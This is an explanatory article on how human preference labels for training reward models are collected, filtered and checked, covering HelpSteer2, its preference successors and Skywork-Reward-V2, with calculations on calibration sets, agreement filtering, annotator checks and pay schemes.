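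The 66% isn't necessarily bias, since longer legal documents may cover more exceptions and the rewriting may have improved the weaker ones. But the experiment suggests that the choices were quick partly because length was an easy clue.

The documents also varied in quality in a way that favoured overall choices. The instructions raised or lowered depth, precision, completeness and three other qualities together, so a document that was better in one was usually better in all six. The study therefore provides little evidence about how lawyers would judge a statement that is fluent but false, and an overall choice would not record that it was better in one respect and worse in another.

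### When separate questions should help

Separate questions matter most when the criteria favour different answers, and the correlation between criteria helps to estimate how often that happens. If the differences between two answers follow a bell curve on both criteria, with correlation r, the criteria conflict in a fraction arccos(r) / π of pairs. That is about 11% for HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.943 and about 18% for HelpSteer's 0.8525. A method that gained five points of accuracy on the conflicting 11% would raise the average over all pairs by only about half a point, roughly the difference between 92.4 and 93.0. Developers should therefore test separate labels on the conflicting pairs, such as RM-Bench's hard comparisons.

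Annotators also need a way to find errors. Without one, a separate question about accuracy achieves little, as Wu and Aji found with their crowdworkers. Reference answers, source documents and practical tests make the question useful. An honest fact-checker given a prediction about next year's election would have to mark nearly every claim "cannot tell".

A strong halo effect cancels the benefit of separate questions, as the earlier calculation showed. A developer can measure the effect with a simple test in which one group of annotators checks a set of claims in polished prose and another checks the same claims as a plain list. If the first group finds fewer errors, the prose is affecting its accuracy judgments, and the developer should use the list. If both groups miss the same errors, the annotators lack knowledge or time, and better sources would help more than another question.

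The missing experiment would randomly assign annotators to give either an overall preference or a separate judgment on each criterion for the same pairs, train a reward model on each set of labels, and test both models on fact-checked pairs where the false answer is better written. Dai's team came closest, but they studied safety rather than accuracy.

Until someone runs it, developers can limit the cost by asking for an overall choice on every pair and sending only some pairs to a fact-checker, ideally those whose answers contradict each other. The Great Fire pair is one example, because its answers give different years. If both answers gave 1665, the mistake would favor neither, so comparing them couldn't train the reward model to prefer the correct date.

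## Calibration sets, repeated labels and filtering

A developer can test whether annotators notice fluent falsehoods by giving them pairs from a calibration set, a collection of items with agreed reference labels. Developers also use these sets to train annotators and align their standards. Comparing annotators only with one another is cheaper, but high agreement can then result from discarding the labels that disagree. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 raised weighted kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.791, partly by discarding such labels. In a controlled test on a follow-up dataset, filtering out disagreement improved a reward model's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

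### Building a calibration set

Annotators should be able to get a calibration item right only by noticing the error. One training example in the guidelines that Wang and colleagues published with the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset doesn't meet this standard. The task is to list four ways to increase oxygen emissions, with lower-case letters as markers. The worse answer contains the false claim that faster respiration releases more oxygen, but it also uses capital letters, so someone who knows no biology can choose correctly by looking at the letters. The Great Fire pair is a better item because B looks better in every respect except the year.

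Developers can find fluent falsehoods by fact-checking a sample of their own model's answers. Planted errors are easier to produce but may also be easier to spot. The calibration set needs about as many pairs where the longer answer is correct as pairs where the shorter one is, or annotators will learn to pick the shorter one. It also needs pairs where both answers are wrong. The same guidelines include a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, with 8 pm and 10 pm as the answers. The correct time is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving, so annotators should mark neither answer as valid.

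Reference labels for factual items should come from sources rather than from a vote or an expert's memory. Huang and colleagues found that even specialists miss many errors in their own fields. Ideally, two people look up each fact separately and record where they found it.

The correct label also depends on the instructions. Wang and colleagues told annotators to judge answers first on how well they follow the prompt, then on correctness, formatting and clarity. If only one answer is correct, annotators should rate it "much better". That makes −3 the reference label for the Great Fire pair, so an annotator who chose 2 because B is more informative would be five points away.

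Annotators then work through some of the items as training, with an explanation after each. Wang and colleagues report that annotators for the original HelpSteer had to pass a training course and trial assignments before they could join. An entry test shows only what people can do when they know they are being tested, so the developer also has to hide other items among the ordinary pairs to learn how they usually work. The developer has to keep adding new hidden items, since annotators may remember old ones or share them. Hidden pairs should also appear with their answers in both orders. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, which may partly be an effect of position.

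If annotators who do well on other items disagree about one, the guidelines may be the cause. While collecting HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had to clarify whether a coherence rating should take earlier turns of the conversation into account, and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. In the Great Fire case, annotators might disagree about whether one wrong digit makes an answer incorrect. The developer can add a rule and ask annotators to relabel the affected pairs.

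### How many items a test needs

A short test measures accuracy poorly. If an annotator is right with probability p on each of n independent items, the standard error of their score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 85% accuracy, 20 items give a standard error of about 8 percentage points, 50 items about 5, and 200 items about 2.5.

With a pass mark of 15 out of 20 items, about 7% of annotators with a true accuracy of 85% would fail, and 25% of those with a true accuracy of 65% would pass. With 50 items and a pass mark of 38, those figures fall to 3% and 7%.

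Accuracy on fluent falsehoods needs a separate score, because an annotator who misses all ten in a set of 50 hidden items can still score 80% overall by getting the rest right. Ten items are too few to judge one annotator, since the standard error at 85% accuracy is 11 percentage points. The developer can either hide more of these items over several weeks or combine the results from all annotators. The combined score also indicates whether a majority vote would make the labels on such items more or less accurate.

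### Quality control in HelpSteer2

HelpSteer had one annotator per answer. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues recruited about 1,000 annotators through Scale AI, and at least three of them rated each answer from 0 to 4. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated the answer. The average was 3.41 annotators per answer, so about a fifth of answers needed the extra ratings if every answer had either three or five annotators.

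The researchers kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most. Scale AI gave every annotation at least two human reviews as well as automatic checks, and removed the work of annotators it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped prompts if the helpfulness ratings for either answer still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. In total, they and Scale AI excluded about half of all annotations.

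Two later datasets used similar rules for pairwise preferences. The table gives quadratic-weighted kappa at each stage.

| Dataset | Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | Initial labels | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | Clearer guidelines, reviews, removals and the three closest ratings | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | Widely spread ratings dropped | 0.791 |
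| HelpSteer2-Preference | Raw labels | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Three closest labels kept, widely spread ones dropped | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Pairs averaging close to zero dropped | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three closest labels kept, widely spread ones dropped | 0.890 |

### Better labels or just fewer disagreements

All of the increase in kappa in HelpSteer2-Preference came from choosing which labels and pairs to keep, which doesn't make any annotator's judgment more accurate. For example, if four annotators give a pair −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three labels are −1, 2 and 3. These still span four points, so the team drops the pair.

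Keeping only the labels that agree most can produce agreement even when the labels are random. If five annotators toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three will always make the same choice. Keeping the closest three therefore gives perfect agreement on a random label. The same problem affects ratings from 0 to 4, because any five of them include three within two points of one another.

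Discarding pairs with widely spread labels has a similar effect. If three annotators pick at random from HelpSteer2-Preference's six options, about 28% of pairs pass the two-point limit, and weighted kappa among those pairs is about 0.83. The real annotators agreed far more than random labelling would produce, since the team dropped only 10% of pairs. Developers should report the share of pairs they discarded alongside kappa, because kappa can be high after filtering even when the labels are random.

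The exact effect of HelpSteer2's clearer guidelines is unknown, because the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 also reflects reviews, removals and the choice of the closest ratings, and the team gave no separate figures. Selection alone raised kappa by 0.389 in HelpSteer2-Preference, more than the total rise of 0.326 for helpfulness in HelpSteer2, so it could account for most of the improvement. However, agreement about verbosity also rose by 0.194 in the first step. Clearer guidelines and better annotators may explain some of that, although choosing the people who agreed most across all five ratings could have the same effect.

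In the final step, filtering alone raised kappa for helpfulness by 0.085, from 0.706 to 0.791. The filter used only helpfulness ratings. Kappa also rose by 0.078 for correctness, which the annotators rated almost identically to helpfulness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. If the filter had mainly removed careless work, agreement should have risen more evenly across attributes.

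HelpSteer3-Preference recruited more than 6,400 annotators, with relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for code. Its kappa of 0.890 includes pairs whose average preference was close to zero, so it is best compared with the 0.843 for HelpSteer2-Preference. Kappa also depends on how much of the scale people use. It was 0.896 for general questions and 0.857 for multilingual ones, where annotators gave milder preferences. Multiplying one minus kappa by the variance of the preferences gives about 0.43 for general questions and 0.41 for multilingual ones, so the typical disagreement was almost the same size in both groups.

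Annotators' written explanations are some evidence that the guidelines kept them focused on substance. A language model classified the explanations in HelpSteer2-Preference, and only 5.9% mentioned qualities such as friendliness or an authoritative tone, compared with 61.4% for correctness or completeness. But the explanations may understate the influence of tone, because annotators who trust a confident answer may sincerely say they chose it because it was correct.

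### Effects on reward models

Wang and colleagues compared HelpSteer2 with older datasets by training the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on each. Open Assistant is a public dataset written and rated by volunteers. The scores are from RewardBench.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
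| Helpful and Harmless | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

HelpSteer2 had better quality control than HelpSteer and beat it by 22.7 points, but the two also differed in other ways. HelpSteer's prompts were business tasks such as summarising documents, while most of HelpSteer2's came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. HelpSteer2's answers came from stronger and more varied models and were three times as long. The researchers also combined the five ratings into one score using weights chosen for their performance on RewardBench, which probably inflates the result.

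About 18 of the 22.7 points come from safety and reasoning. The team hadn't collected HelpSteer2 with either in mind and didn't expect the good results there. Harder chat pairs, which are closest to what the annotators judged, account for about 5 points. On ordinary chat pairs, the HelpSteer model was slightly better.

Wang and colleagues later isolated the effect of filtering by using HelpSteer2-Preference to train reward models with and without it:

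| Training labels | Overall | Harder chat |
|---|---|---|
| Fully filtered | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| Widely spread pairs included | 92.7 | 84.2 |
| Widely spread pairs included, all labels used | 92.3 | 82.2 |

Filtering therefore helped a little, even though it left less data. The comparison may understate its benefit, because all three models had first trained on HelpSteer2's filtered helpfulness ratings. But each RewardBench item has a clear winner, so the benchmark can't measure whether a reward model has lost the ability to recognise a close call. It also doesn't measure how well the models resist fluent falsehoods.

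### Checking annotators against experts and themselves

Developers also need to know which annotators are paying attention. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways to find out. An expert can label some of the same pairs as the annotator, or the annotator can unknowingly label some pairs twice.

They assume that an annotator considers a share η of pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. The chance of matching the expert is then

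(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how clearly careful annotators and the expert prefer the same answers. For a single pair, c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that a careful annotator picks A and q is the chance that the expert does. The chance of matching one's own earlier label is

(1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

where δ/2 is how often even a careful annotator changes their mind.

The table compares a fully careful annotator with one who guesses on a fifth of pairs:

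| Check | Careful on every pair | Careful on 80% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, close pairs (p = q = 0.75) | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Expert, clear pairs (p = q = 0.95) | 90.5% | 82.4% |
| Repeated pairs (δ = 0.1) | 95.0% | 86.0% |

Careful annotators disagree with the expert so often on close pairs that expert checks on those pairs hardly reveal carelessness. For an annotator who is careful 90% of the time, one repeated pair provides about as much statistical information, by the team's measure, as 36 expert checks on close pairs.

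Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that even an ideal expert check would need roughly 100 to 500 pairs per annotator on three public datasets where many preferences are close, including HelpSteer, and far fewer on a fourth dataset with clearer preferences. If annotators label 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly check could cover a large share of their work, and a company that could afford this might as well have the experts label the data.

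Repeated pairs measure consistency rather than accuracy, so an annotator who always chooses the longer answer will pass. The method also depends on careful annotators rarely changing their minds, which is doubtful for pairs on which they have no real preference, like the greetings that people scored so differently in the study by Ghafouri and colleagues. The repeated pairs should therefore have a fairly clear winner.

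Careful annotators can fail a hidden test that pairs true answers with fluent falsehoods. In the earlier model of missed errors, they choose the true answer only 41% of the time, so an annotator who chooses at random, and is right 50% of the time, would score higher. A developer who took low scores as a sign of laziness would dismiss the careful annotators. If annotators do poorly on these pairs but well on repeated pairs, that suggests they need better sources or more time.

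### Paying for quality

Liu, Wang and colleagues also examine how to base pay on these checks, comparing a bonus for passing a test with pay that rises steadily with the test score. A fixed fee per label gives annotators little reason to check facts, because being careful takes effort and the company can't see how careful they are.

When annotators earn a bonus for reaching a pass mark, extra effort raises their expected pay mainly if they score near it. Annotators comfortably above it gain almost nothing by being more careful, whereas pay that rises with the score rewards improvement at every level.

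The team measured how much the company loses under each scheme compared with observing effort directly. With n checks, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus and 1/n under steadily rising pay. Raising the number of checks from 25 to 100 would cut the loss to about 42% of its original size under a bonus and to 25% under rising pay. No contract can make the loss shrink faster than 1/n. Earlier work had favoured bonuses, but it assumed that workers choose from a few fixed levels of effort rather than any level between none and full.

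These results describe how quickly the loss falls as checks accumulate, not which scheme is cheaper at a given number of checks. They also assume that annotators understand the contract and choose their effort accordingly. If pay depends only on consistency, annotators can most easily earn more by following a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer answer. Including hidden factual items in the score would reduce their pay for following that rule, provided the longer answer is often wrong.

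### Extending human labels with AI

Skywork-Reward-V2 used a small, carefully checked set of human labels to correct a much larger collection. Over about nine months, fewer than 20 people, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each. This suggests a total of roughly 100,000 human labels for a final training set of 26 million pairs.

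A language model first described each pair, including the type of task, how objective the task was and what a good answer should contain. Annotators used these notes, along with search engines and AI assistants, but had to make the final judgment themselves. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested how much this support mattered by having the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs. The table shows the average scores across several benchmarks for reward models trained with these labels.

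| What annotators could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 |
| Also the notes on each pair | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

The 0.4-point gain from unaided labels could be noise, since reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling. Full support raised the score by 3.2 points. This is the most direct evidence here that giving annotators ways to check answers improves a reward model, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of search from that of AI assistance.

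The human labels then determined which pairs the AI models labelled next. In each of eight rounds, the team looked for eight unchecked pairs similar to each human-labelled pair that the current reward model got wrong. When the model's prediction was correct and had probability p, they looked for 8(1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up, which gives four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also compared methods by how often they reproduced the verified human labels:

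| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The people who made the verified labels had used AI tools themselves, so the test somewhat favours methods that combine the two.

No person checked the labels on the remaining tens of millions of pairs before training. If the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's existing label, the team didn't ask the language models to label it again. They also trained a second reward model on the human-verified labels alone and used it as a further check. When they later compared a sample of the results with human judgments, people agreed with 86% of the labels the process had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

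This saves a lot of money but can preserve a shared error. If both reward models give higher scores to polished prose, both will rank B above A in the Great Fire pair, and the false label will pass without anyone checking the date. The final models' high scores on RM-Bench's hard comparisons are some evidence that such errors passed less often than in earlier datasets.

### What filtering can remove

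Filtering by agreement can discard the label from the only annotator who checked the facts. Suppose five people label the Great Fire pair −3, 1, 2, 2 and 2, and only the first looked up the year. Keeping the three closest labels removes the −3 and leaves a unanimous preference for the false answer.

Removing annotators who often disagree with others can also discard all the work of those who check facts more carefully. In the model of missed errors, someone who always notices the wrong year would agree with a randomly chosen colleague on 46% of pairs like this one, while someone who never notices it would agree on 54%. Before removing anyone, a developer should therefore check that annotator's results on items with sourced reference labels.

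Minority preferences can disappear in the same way. If two annotators give −2 and three give 2, the closest three labels are all 2, just as they would be if everyone had agreed. Asking two more people when the first three disagree can therefore make a real division of opinion look like consensus. The developer can prevent this by storing every label and using only the filtered ones for factual questions. Skywork-Reward-V2's annotators also had to follow written criteria for each pair, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge may leave out minority preferences.

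Filters also remove hard cases. HelpSteer2-Preference dropped the 22% of pairs whose labels averaged close to zero, and Skywork-Reward-V2's annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide. Some of these pairs are ties, but others may contain an error that only half the annotators noticed, and those are among the most useful for teaching a reward model about accuracy. Sending contested factual pairs to a fact-checker would preserve them. This takes more work than deleting them, but the disagreement narrows down which pairs need checking.

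Reference labels can spread the mistakes of the people who wrote them. If one of 20 hidden items has the wrong answer, a perfect annotator scores 95%, which does little harm. A wrong answer in the training items is worse because every annotator learns it, so errors that might have been scattered become shared. Skywork-Reward-V2 has roughly 260 training pairs for every human label, so a mistaken habit among fewer than 20 annotators could affect a large part of the dataset. Developers can reduce the risk by showing annotators the source for each reference label, letting them challenge the label with a better source, and rechecking any item that their most accurate annotators get wrong.
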